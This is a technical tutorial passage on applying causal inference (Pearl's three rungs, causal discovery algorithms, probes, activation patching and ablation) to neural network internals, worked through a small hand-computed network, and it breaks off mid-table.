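# Causal discovery and causal abstraction in neural networks: observation, intervention and counterfactual applied to model internals

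## Causal models, the three rungs, and a network as a causal model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs are close to what its developers want. Nobody picks the weights by hand, and reading them reveals little about how the program gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for the parts and steps behind a behaviour. They mostly describe their findings in causal terms, saying, for example, that one component "causes" a language model to refuse a request or that another "mediates" a bias. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that these are claims about causal influence within the model, and that causal inference already has tools for specifying what such claims mean and what evidence they need.

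The most influential of those tools come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Researchers usually apply them in fields such as medicine, where they can collect data but cannot see the mechanism that produces it. In a neural network, they can inspect the whole mechanism, including every weight, so it is not obvious how much of Pearl's framework, or which of its warnings, still applies.

### Causal models and interventions

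A causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. The definition in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. In a medical study, the exogenous variables stand for everything about a patient that the model leaves unexplained. The functions are deterministic, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the endogenous ones.

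An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system computes as usual. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), or do(x) for short. The intervention cuts X off from its usual causes, so if a later variable changes when x is changed, X must have caused that change.

### One drug, three questions

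Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with numbers for all three.

A quarter of a population is resistant to some disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take a certain drug, and 70% of them survive without it. The drug kills everyone else who takes it, while 30% of non-resistant patients survive without it. Doctors cannot observe resistance, but they can observe high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only among resistant people. They give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without. Let X be 1 for a patient who takes the drug and Y be 1 for a patient who survives.

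Rung one concerns what an observer can infer about Y from seeing X. This is written P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it, so the drug looks very effective.

Rung two covers what happens to Y if someone sets X, written P(y|do(x)). If a health official gives the drug to the whole population, only the resistant quarter survives, so P(Y = 1|do(X = 1)) is 25%. If the official withholds it from everyone, 40% survive, so treating everyone causes more deaths than treating no one. In the records, treated patients survived more often because doctors had given the drug mainly to patients who already had a good chance of surviving.

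Rung three concerns a case that has already happened. For example, if a patient did not get the drug and died, we can ask whether the patient would have lived with it. If Yₓ′ is the value Y would have taken had X been x′, the answer is P(Yₓ′ = 1|x, y), where x and y record what happened (no drug, death) and x′ is the alternative (drug). To compute it, we use the facts of the case to narrow down the patient's exogenous values, change X, and rerun the functions with those values held fixed. About 48.3% of the population goes untreated and dies, and only 1.05% of the population is both in that group and resistant. Resistant patients are the only ones the drug would have saved, so the probability is 1.05 divided by 48.3, or roughly 2%. Among untreated patients who survived, the same calculation gives 11%. The other 89% would have died of the treatment, so the doctors were choosing well when they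 withheld it.

No trial could have measured that 2% directly, since nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them. It came from the functions.

### Why lower rungs do not settle higher ones

The gap between the records and the policy in this example is typical of causal models. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost every causal model, knowing every observational probability is not enough to determine all the effects of interventions, and knowing the effect of every intervention is not enough to determine all the counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over causal models has zero probability of being an exception. To answer questions on a higher rung using data from a lower one, a researcher has to bring in assumptions from somewhere other than the data.

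The step from interventions to counterfactuals is harder to believe, but two models can agree on all observations and interventions and still disagree about a counterfactual. Suppose that in both models one coin flip determines whether a patient is treated, and each patient also has a second, unseen coin flip. In model A, the second flip alone determines survival and the treatment does nothing. In model B, patients whose second flip is heads survive only if treated, and those with tails survive only if untreated. Both models produce the same hospital records, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treatment and outcome, and the same randomised trial results, with half of the patients surviving whether or not they are treated. But for a patient who was treated and died, model A implies that they would have died without the treatment too, while model B implies that they would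 have survived.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related topological theorem that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a negligible set of models. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, asks how much information is missing and answers with a construction that resembles a network. One coin flip feeds a layer of m variables, each of which copies it. Each of these may or may not connect to each variable in a second layer of m variables. A second-layer variable equals 1 only if the coin and all the first-layer variables connected to it equal 1. Without intervention, every variable always equals the coin, whatever the connections are. With ten variables per layer there are 100 possible connections and 2^100 possible wirings, all of which generate exactly the same data, so no amount of observation can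 distinguish them. An experimenter could find all the connections with ten interventions, setting first-layer variables to 0 one at a time and seeing which second-layer variables then never equal 1.

The theorem applies only to people who have data from a system but not its functions. In a footnote, Bareinboim and colleagues grant that anyone who has the mechanisms, as in parts of physics or molecular biology, can "read off" any causal answer by running them. They also note that the rungs can collapse into one another in exceptional cases, such as when the functional relationships are deterministic.

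### The network as a causal model

A trained network easily meets the definition of a causal model. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A layer is a set of neurons or other units that compute in parallel, usually from the previous layer's output. Most language models are transformers, which also have attention heads and a residual stream. An attention head brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, in proportions that it computes from the text. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it.

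An activation is the number a neuron takes, or the list of numbers a layer takes, when the network processes an input. Activations are the variables of the causal model, and the weights, together with the fixed functions, determine the function for each variable. The input comes from outside the model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a three-step network this way: the first layer's activations are a function of the input, the second layer's are a function of the first's, and the output is a function of the second's. Pearl's definition also requires a probability distribution, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the distribution over inputs that represents the behaviour under study, such as arithmetic prompts. Any probability about a network's internals therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

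All three rungs can then be applied inside the network. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. On rung one, a researcher asks whether some pattern of activations predicts refusal across many prompts. On rung two, the researcher overwrites the activations at some layer with a fixed value and measures how often the model now refuses. On rung three, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a user got past the model's safeguards and asks what change in the activations would have produced a refusal. A positive result on rung one supports the claim that the activations predict refusal, but not that they produce it. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe the first kind of finding as if it were the second.

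### A network small enough to compute by hand

The running example is a network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). It fits on half a page and is a reduced version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023).

The task comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to test abstract thinking in children and apes. The input is two pairs of objects, which count as alike if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Here numbers stand in for the objects, so 3, 1, 2, 5 is "alike" because neither pair matches, while 3, 1, 2, 2 is not because only the second pair matches.

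The network has thirteen variables: four inputs (x1 to x4), a layer of four neurons (h1 to h4), another layer of four (k1 to k4), and one output, y. Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An output of 0 means "alike" and anything above 0 means "not alike". The coefficients in the formulas below are the network's weights, and any weight not shown is zero.

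| Variable | Function | Input 3, 1, 2, 2 | Input 3, 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | ReLU(x3 − x4) | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | ReLU(x4 − x3) | 0 | 3 |
| k1 | ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) | 2 | 0 |
| k2 | ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2) | 0 | 1 |
| k3 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | 2 | 2 |
| k4 | ReLU(h3 + h4) | 0 | 3 |
| y | ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4) | 0.02 | 0 |

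In the first run, the input is 3, 1, 2, 2. At most one of h1 and h2 is ever above 0, and their sum is the gap between x1 and x2, which is 2 here. The sum of h3 and h4 is the gap between x3 and x4, which is 0 here. In the next layer, k1 and k2 together hold the difference between the two gaps, while k3 and k4 hold the gaps themselves. The output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which is above 0, so the answer is "not alike". In the second run, the sum before the last ReLU is 1 − 1.98 − 2.97 = −3.95. ReLU turns that into 0, so the answer is "alike".

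With the two weights at −0.99, a single unequal pair leaves one hundredth of its gap, which keeps the output above 0. If the weights were exactly −1, a single unequal pair would cancel to 0 and come out as "alike". If they were positive, any unequal pair would push the output above 0, and the network would get two unequal pairs wrong. At −0.99, the network still gets two unequal pairs wrong when one gap is more than 199 times the other, but this never happens with small whole numbers.

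An intervention works on this network as it does on any causal model. If we run the input 3, 1, 2, 2 again but set h3 to 2, that value replaces the result of h3's usual function, ReLU(x3 − x4), while later units keep their usual functions. Then k1 and k2 are both 0, k3 and k4 are both 2, the sum is −3.96, and y is 0. The output has switched to "alike" although the second pair in the input is still 2 and 2.

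That took one line of arithmetic, and on a large model it takes a few lines of code. Researchers in hardly any other science can do this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". The network has no unrecorded internal causes, experiments on it harm no patients, and a researcher can repeat the same run with one thing changed. The hierarchy theorem is about people who lack the functions, so it doesn't limit a researcher who has them from the weights.

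### The missing noise

Some people doubt that a network qualifies as a causal model. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues in a footnote that Pearl-style causal models require exogenous noise and a network's computations are deterministic, so there is no well-formed causal model at the level of the network unless someone extends the theory.

The objection is wrong about where the randomness has to be. In Pearl's definition, the functions are deterministic. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that a deterministic causal model puts all the probability on the exogenous variables. In a network the input is the exogenous variable, so a distribution over inputs provides all the randomness the definition needs. In Asiaee's model, for example, the input and the intervention determine the activations, which become random only when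 a researcher samples inputs and interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues go further and define deterministic causal models with no probability at all, using input variables where other authors have exogenous ones. Interventions on such a model still have definite results, as the example with h3 showed. Language models do pick their words partly at random, but only after the network has computed the probabilities.

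The footnote still has a point, because neurons lack the independent noise that each variable has in a typical medical model. Methods that infer causes from statistical patterns rely on that noise, so they will have trouble without it. The lack of noise also raises the question of whether rung three still differs from rung two in a system where nothing varies once the input is fixed. The network is a causal model despite both points.

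### What the wiring leaves out

Anyone can compute the answer to any causal question about a network, so there is what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call "an obvious sense" in which researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about it. These facts don't provide understanding. A list of the billions of multiplications behind a refusal is a true and complete account of it, but nobody can use it. Intervening on neurons one at a time doesn't help either. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that this shows each neuron to have a causal link to the neurons downstream, which just reproduces the architecture that the engineers designed.

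Geiger, Harding and Icard make the same point about brains. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that even if neuroscientists could record and alter every cell in a brain at will, they would still be far from explaining thought, because good explanations of thinking describe it at a higher level than cells. Researchers now have this kind of access to artificial networks.

In the running example, the higher level is easy to see because the network's makers chose the weights to produce it. The network checks whether the first pair is equal, checks whether the second pair is equal, and compares the two results. A person can understand this description and use it to predict what the network will do with new inputs. But none of the thirteen variables is called "the first pair is equal", and a different procedure could give the same outputs. What would have to be true of the thirteen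 variables for this description to match how the network works, and how could a researcher find out?

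## Observation: probes and statistical causal discovery

The least invasive way to look for such a match is to run the unmodified network on many inputs and study the recorded activations. The resulting evidence is observational, so it is on rung one. Most of this work uses probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activations. Some researchers have more ambitiously used statistical methods that try to infer a causal graph from data.

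### What a probe measures

To build a probe, a researcher collects one layer's activations for many inputs, labels each input with a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some of what researchers have recovered from language models this way: the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, whether a statement is true, and the correct answer where the model's output was wrong.

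If a probe accurately predicts a property from a layer's activations on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues use "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer a question. The probe's estimand is decodability, and whether the network uses the property is a separate question with a different estimand.

Even decodability takes some care to establish. A powerful probe may work out the property itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. The usual check is a control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trains a second, identical probe on the same activations after randomly reassigning the labels among the inputs. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, so any success must come from the probe's own capacity. The property counts as decodable only if the real probe beats this control by a set margin. *Model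 Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be. Scores for different properties are also hard to compare. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that if one probe reads a speaker's identity from a speech model and another reads the speech sounds, their scores don't definitively show which property is more important.

The running example shows how a probe can be accurate on every input in a dataset and still mislead. Suppose the second pair always copies the first, as in 3, 1, 3, 1 or 4, 4, 4, 4. A probe on h1 and h2, the neurons that compare the first pair, can then predict perfectly whether the second pair is equal, by predicting "unequal" whenever h1 + h2 is above 0. But h1 and h2 have no connection to x3 and x4. On the input 3, 1, 2, 2, h1 is still 2, so the probe wrongly predicts an unequal second pair. A control task would not have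 revealed this problem, because it tests the probe's capacity and the problem is in the inputs. The network also outputs "alike" for every copied input, so whether the second pair is equal makes no difference to the output on those inputs.

A property that the neurons do compute may also go unused. With ordinary inputs, a probe can read from h1 and h2 which number in the first pair is larger, since h1 is above 0 when x1 is larger and h2 is above 0 when x2 is larger. The next layer uses only the sum h1 + h2, so if we swap the values of h1 and h2, y stays the same even though the probe's reading flips. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

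A poor score also does not show that the activations are unimportant. When the inputs are random zeros and ones, a linear probe that predicts the network's answer from h1 to h4 is right at most 75% of the time. The answer is "not alike" when exactly one pair is unequal, and no weighted sum of the four neurons can separate that case from the others. Yet the input affects the answer only through these four neurons.

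### Decodability and use in trained networks

These mismatches also occur in networks that are trained rather than built by hand. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in an image. This kind of network keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token from which it computes its final answer. They compared linear probes with activation patching, which here means copying a token from the run on one image into the run on another.

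In the final layers, probes predicted the total count from object-patch tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens from one image into another had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying a token from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. Both images had the same object in that patch, so the token must have carried information about the rest of the image. Probes predicted the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token affected the answer only in the final layers.

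The architecture explains part of this, because whatever an object token holds after the last exchange of information between tokens cannot affect the answer. The middle layers are harder to explain. Huang and Chang call their account preliminary, and it rests on one small model and 20 pairs of images. Patching also failed to restore the full count in their example with four objects, so the middle-layer tokens seem to carry only a rough version of it.

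Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single probe that predicts whether a factual statement is true. The probe uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, while the model follows an instruction to give the wrong answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a few active features out of many, and ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

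They then removed features and counted how often the model's True or False answer flipped. Removing features high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrows to 12% against 8.5% when the rankings come from one half of the statements and the test uses the other half. So features that the probe weights heavily matter more than random ones, but the probe's weights alone don't show which of them the model relies on.

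### From correlations to a graph

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from data, traditionally from observations alone, which variables cause which. The result is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A correlation between two variables doesn't show the direction of causation, but data on three or more variables give further clues. If A causes B, B causes C and nothing else connects them, then A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Statisticians say that A and C are independent given B.

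Constraint-based methods use many such tests to narrow down the graph. The best known is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors' first names, Peter and Clark. It works as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two variables.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Then delete edges between variables that are independent given one neighbour, then given two neighbours, and so on.
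3. Find places where A and C each have an edge to B but not to each other. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, point both arrows into B.
4. Direct as many of the remaining edges as possible without creating a loop or a new case of two arrows meeting as in step 3.

Independence tests usually leave some edges undirected. A chain from A through B to C, the same chain in reverse, and a graph in which B causes both A and C all produce the same independences. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation, since the tests can recover only a class of graphs that fit equally well.

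Score-based methods score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and look for the highest score. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18, so these methods mostly search greedily, changing one arrow at a time.

A more recent approach turns the search into the kind of smooth problem that neural network training solves. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names NOTEARS, from 2018, as the example. NOTEARS writes each variable as a weighted sum of the others and collects the weights in a table W, where a nonzero entry in row i and column j is an arrow from i to j. It then looks for the W that predicts the data best while keeping the weights small and the graph free of loops. The loop condition is

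h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables, W ∘ W is the table with every weight squared, exp is the matrix exponential and tr adds up the diagonal. The exponential adds up the strength of all paths of every length, and a path that returns to its starting point shows up on the diagonal. With two variables and arrows of weight a and b in opposite directions, h(W) is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is 0 only if one of the arrows is missing. Because h is smooth, a computer can reduce it step by step, with no need to try out graphs one at a time.

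*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) applies this to a language model. It takes the 64 most frequently active features from a sparse autoencoder and fits a table W to them with the same loop penalty. The paper attributes this penalty to DAGMA, a successor that uses a different formula. To check the result, it moves from observation to intervention and compares the effect of ablating well-connected features with that of ablating random ones.

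### Hidden common causes

All of these methods need assumptions. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists those behind PC: the variables have no hidden common causes, the graph has no loops, and causal faithfulness holds. A feedforward network has no loops, but the other two assumptions are doubtful.

A common cause is hidden if it affects two or more of the recorded variables but is not in the data. In principle a network has no hidden common causes, but in practice nobody gives a discovery algorithm every activation of a large model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, point out that a transformer's residual stream carries the output of every earlier layer forward, so anything they leave out of the analysis can still affect several of the variables they include.

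Recording everything inside the network would still miss causes outside it. When the second pair copies the first, h1 and h3 are always equal, although neither affects the other and no neuron affects both. Their common cause is whatever produced the inputs. Such links are common in text. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found an apparent connection from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call it spurious and suspect that the two simply occur in the same sentences.

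There is a variant of PC, called FCI, that allows for hidden common causes. It pays for this by committing to fewer edges.

### Real edges that leave no correlation

The causal faithfulness assumption is that every statistical independence in the data reflects a missing causal path. The PC algorithm relies on this assumption each time it deletes an edge. Causal faithfulness is unrelated to whether an explanation of a model is faithful.

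If the four inputs in the running example are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), the two inputs in each pair are equal half the time, and the four combinations below are equally likely.

| First pair | Second pair | k1 | k2 | k3 | k4 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

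PC returns a graph with no edges when its three variables are whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, and y. Whether the first pair is equal or unequal, y is above 0 half of the time, so the first pair's status carries no information about the output by itself. The same is true of the second pair. PC finds every two of the three variables independent and deletes both true edges in its first round. Among inputs with an equal second pair, the first pair's status and y completely determine each other, but PC only runs that test on edges that remain after the first round.

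Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, analyse this pattern and note that greedy score-based search depends on the same assumption, since it adds one edge at a time. They propose testing variables three at a time. That would work here because the two pairs are never both equal when y is above 0, whereas three independent variables would produce that combination an eighth of the time. The test still does not show which variable is the effect, because any two of them determine the third. The data would look the same if the output and the second pair together caused the first pair's status.

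This failure requires a very particular distribution of inputs. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, a pair is equal only a tenth of the time. Then y is above 0 in 90% of cases when the first pair is equal and in 10% when it is unequal, and PC recovers exactly the right graph. But researchers often balance their datasets so that each property holds half of the time, which hides the edges. An approximate balance also makes them hard to detect. If pairs are equal 51% of the time, the correlation between a pair's status and the output is about 0.02, and a standard test needs almost 10,000 inputs for a 50% chance of detecting it.

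Edges can also disappear because two paths cancel. Marx and colleagues cite a classic example in which a contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. The running example comes close to this, because k3 removes 99% of what k1 adds when only the first pair is unequal.

### How common near-cancellation is

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) shows why the standard defence of causal faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero if the edge strengths are random, is not enough. With limited data, nobody can distinguish a very small correlation from none, so an algorithm like PC needs strong faithfulness. This means that every correlation the graph does not rule out, including those that remain after holding other variables fixed, must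 be larger in magnitude than some threshold λ. For a fixed number of variables, λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so a λ of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 samples.

Uhler and colleagues generated random linear models with normally distributed noise and edge weights between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models failed strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1 and about 90% failed at 0.01. About 70% failed at λ = 0.001, a threshold that corresponds to a million samples. Models with larger or denser graphs failed more often.

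Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the failure rate for several graph shapes, and the bounds varied greatly. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 9% for a tree, where only one path connects any two variables. It is more than 99.9% for a graph in which one variable affects eight others in parallel and all eight affect a last one. Making every edge strong prevented most of the failures in trees but hardly any in the parallel graphs, because strong paths can cancel too. A layer of a neural network is also a set of parallel paths. Training does not produce uniformly random weights, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but they give no reason to expect that real networks avoid such failures.

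### Exact dependence and missing noise

PC has a further problem with networks, because each layer is an exact function of earlier ones. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains the problem with a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Once X is fixed, Y cannot vary, so it carries no further information about Z, and PC wrongly deletes the edge between them. PC also correctly deletes the edge between X and Z, because Y accounts for their correlation, so Z is left with no causes.

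The table above contains a similar case, in which all four k neurons feed directly into y. When the order-independent version of PC is run on k1 to k4 and y, it first deletes the edges connecting k3 and k4 to y, because each is independent of y by itself. But k3 and k4 together determine k1, which is 1 only when k3 is 1 and k4 is 0. When PC later holds k3 and k4 fixed, k1 cannot vary, so the test finds no dependence and PC deletes the edge between k1 and y as well. The same happens to k2 and to every other edge among the five variables, so PC returns an empty graph for a layer in which every neuron affects the output.

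More data would not help, because these independences are real. *Factored space models* (2024) shows that when some variables are exact functions of others, there is in general no graph whose missing connections match the independences in the data. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews attempts to adapt PC-style methods to such systems. These include detecting the exact relations and dropping the variables that others determine, which in a network would leave only the inputs.

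LiNGAM can recover the direction of every arrow in a causal graph from observations if each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent, non-Gaussian noise. Activations have no such noise. Fitting a weighted sum to them still leaves a residual, but Yin and colleagues explain that this is only the error from approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one. That error depends on the variables in the sum, which violates LiNGAM's independence assumption.

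### The wrong functions and too few samples

A weighted sum can fit the data exactly and still have the wrong weights. Over the four rows of the table, y equals 0.01·k1 + 0.01·k2 exactly, and no other exact fit has smaller weights in total. A method that penalizes large weights will therefore leave out k3 and k4, whose true weights are −0.99, and give k1 and k2 a hundredth of their true weight of 1. If the method predicts y from the status of the two pairs instead, the best weight for both is zero.

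More flexible functions need more data. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate causal discovery with neural networks can be under ideal conditions. They generated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables and about five edges, using small random neural networks as the functions and independent noise so that the usual assumptions held. They then trained a separate network for every variable and every possible set of causes, and scored every possible graph so that the search could not miss a good one. With 8,000 samples, almost 25% of the edges were still wrong on average. The method identified the structure in 26 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000.

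Four practical methods, two of them successors of NOTEARS, did no better on graphs with ten variables. Their error did not fall consistently with more samples, and it was higher on datasets with a lower estimated λ (rank correlation −0.46). Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a different approach, but acknowledge that real-world data may behave differently from their synthetic data.

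Researchers can collect as many samples from a network as they want, but they also face far more variables. Yin and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small used 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features at each of twelve layers. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem in climate science, where a single variable, such as the surface temperature of the Pacific, consists of many measurements. Treating every measurement as a variable requires many independence tests, and errors in early tests spread to later ones. If researchers average the measurements first, they may lose the connection they were looking for. In the running example with binary inputs, the average of h1 to h4 has exactly zero correlation with y. Ninad and colleagues recommend testing whole groups of measurements against each other. Testing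 whole layers of a network this way could at best recover its known architecture.

### What the layer order adds

Knowledge of the architecture is also the best reason to think observation can still be useful. PC tests so many combinations because it is not given the order of the variables. In a network, earlier layers affect later ones and never the reverse. Uhler and colleagues point out that in their three-variable example, when the order is known, discovery only requires testing whether each variable still depends on each earlier one once the other earlier ones are fixed. Faithfulness is then no longer an issue. For the two pairs and the output, this means testing the first pair against y with the second pair fixed, the test PC never reached. The order does not help with exact dependence, because k1 still cannot vary when k2, k3 and k4 are fixed.

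Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, uses the known order of the network's layers. It runs the network once on each input and records the activations. It then predicts each component from all the earlier ones using Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. The nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit, the small part of the network that produces a behaviour. CircuitLasso needs no constraint against loops, because the layer order already rules them out.

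CircuitLasso does not have to infer the order of the variables, so it also avoids a known weakness of NOTEARS. Yin and colleagues recount a 2021 critique by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, who found that methods like NOTEARS could do well on synthetic benchmarks by exploiting the variables' variances, and that sorting the variables by variance often did about as well.

Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a set of partly artificial transformers with known circuits. They used its 16 main synthetic cases and one real task, in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For comparison, they ran edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-ig, which estimate how replacing the signal along an edge would change the output. The error is the number of edges by which the recovered circuit differs from the true one. The bottom row gives the error for a method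 that always returns an empty circuit, calculated from the number of true edges in each case.

| Method | Mean errors, all 17 tasks | Mean errors, 16 synthetic cases | True edges found, synthetic cases | Mean seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.4 | 40% | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.2 | 49% | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.1 | 30% | 33.7 |
| Empty circuit | – | 3.3 | 0% | – |

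CircuitLasso comes close to the best intervention-based method in a third of the time, using only observations. But the benchmark is a weak test for all three methods because its synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges, so a method that returned no edges would average just 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averages about one error fewer than that, and in four of the 16 cases it finds no true edge. Most of its errors are missed edges, as expected from a linear method that prefers small weights. On the one real task, the averages imply about 16 wrong edges for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso lowers the mean error to 2.84 but takes 3.7 times as long, which removes the speed advantage.

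Yin and colleagues claim only to recover which components depend on which, not a causal model of the network. They call the regression a "surrogate" and say that the assumptions of no hidden common causes, independent noise and linear functions hold at best approximately in a transformer. They also warn against reading the weights as causal effects.

### What is left to discover

A neural network's weights already contain its complete causal graph, so "discovery" here, unlike in medicine, can mean finding which of the known edges matter for some behaviour. CircuitLasso is useful for quickly listing candidate edges, which researchers can then test by intervening.

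It can also mean finding a smaller graph over better variables, such as "the first pair is equal" in place of h1 and h2. Yin and colleagues take a step toward this by running CircuitLasso on the features of GPT-2 small and labeling the features by hand. One chain of features for words ending in "-self" runs from layer 8 to layer 12. Another path leads from a feature for eating to one for hunger in the next layer. Yin and colleagues describe this path as seemingly "anti-causal" because people get hungry before they eat. But the arrows describe the order of computation, which can differ from the order of events in the world, so a network can reasonably compute "hunger" from a mention of food.

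Researchers have to choose the variables before running a causal discovery algorithm, and even the right variables don't establish how the network computes its answers. With random digits as inputs, PC correctly found that the equality of each pair affects the output. But these variables depend only on the network's inputs and outputs, so PC would return the same graph for any network that gives the same answers, including one that never compares the pairs and looks up every answer in a memorised list. To tell such networks apart, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

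## Intervention: what patching and ablation measure

To intervene on a network's internals, a researcher chooses which component to change, what value to give it, which prompts to run, and how to measure the output. Each choice affects the result, so the claim that a component has an effect is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure with an example from GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. To find out how, researchers collected many such prompts and measured the probability the model gives to end years after the start year minus the probability it gives to the others. They wrote a second set of prompts in which the start year puts almost no limit on the end year. They treated each attention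 head and each MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons that works alongside the attention heads) as one component. They then overwrote components, let the rest of the model compute as usual and recorded how the measure changed.

Common interventions differ in the new value they give a component. Zero ablation sets the component to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling uses its value on another input, picked at random. Activation patching usually copies the value from a run on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the original prompt in one respect.

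### One neuron, several effects

In the running example, the input is 3, 1, 2, 2, so h1 (how far the first number exceeds the second) is 2, and the output is 0.02, or "not alike". The table shows what happens to that output when we replace h1, and how many answers change when we do the same on inputs of random digits from 0 to 9.

| New value of h1 | Output on 3, 1, 2, 2 | Answers changed on random digits |
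|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 ("alike") | 45% |
| Mean over random digits (1.65) | 0.0165 ("not alike") | 10% |
| Value from a random input | 0 in 55% of draws, otherwise above 0 | 29% |
| Value from the run on 3, 1, 2, 5 | 0.02 ("not alike") | – |
| Value from the run on 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 ("alike") | – |

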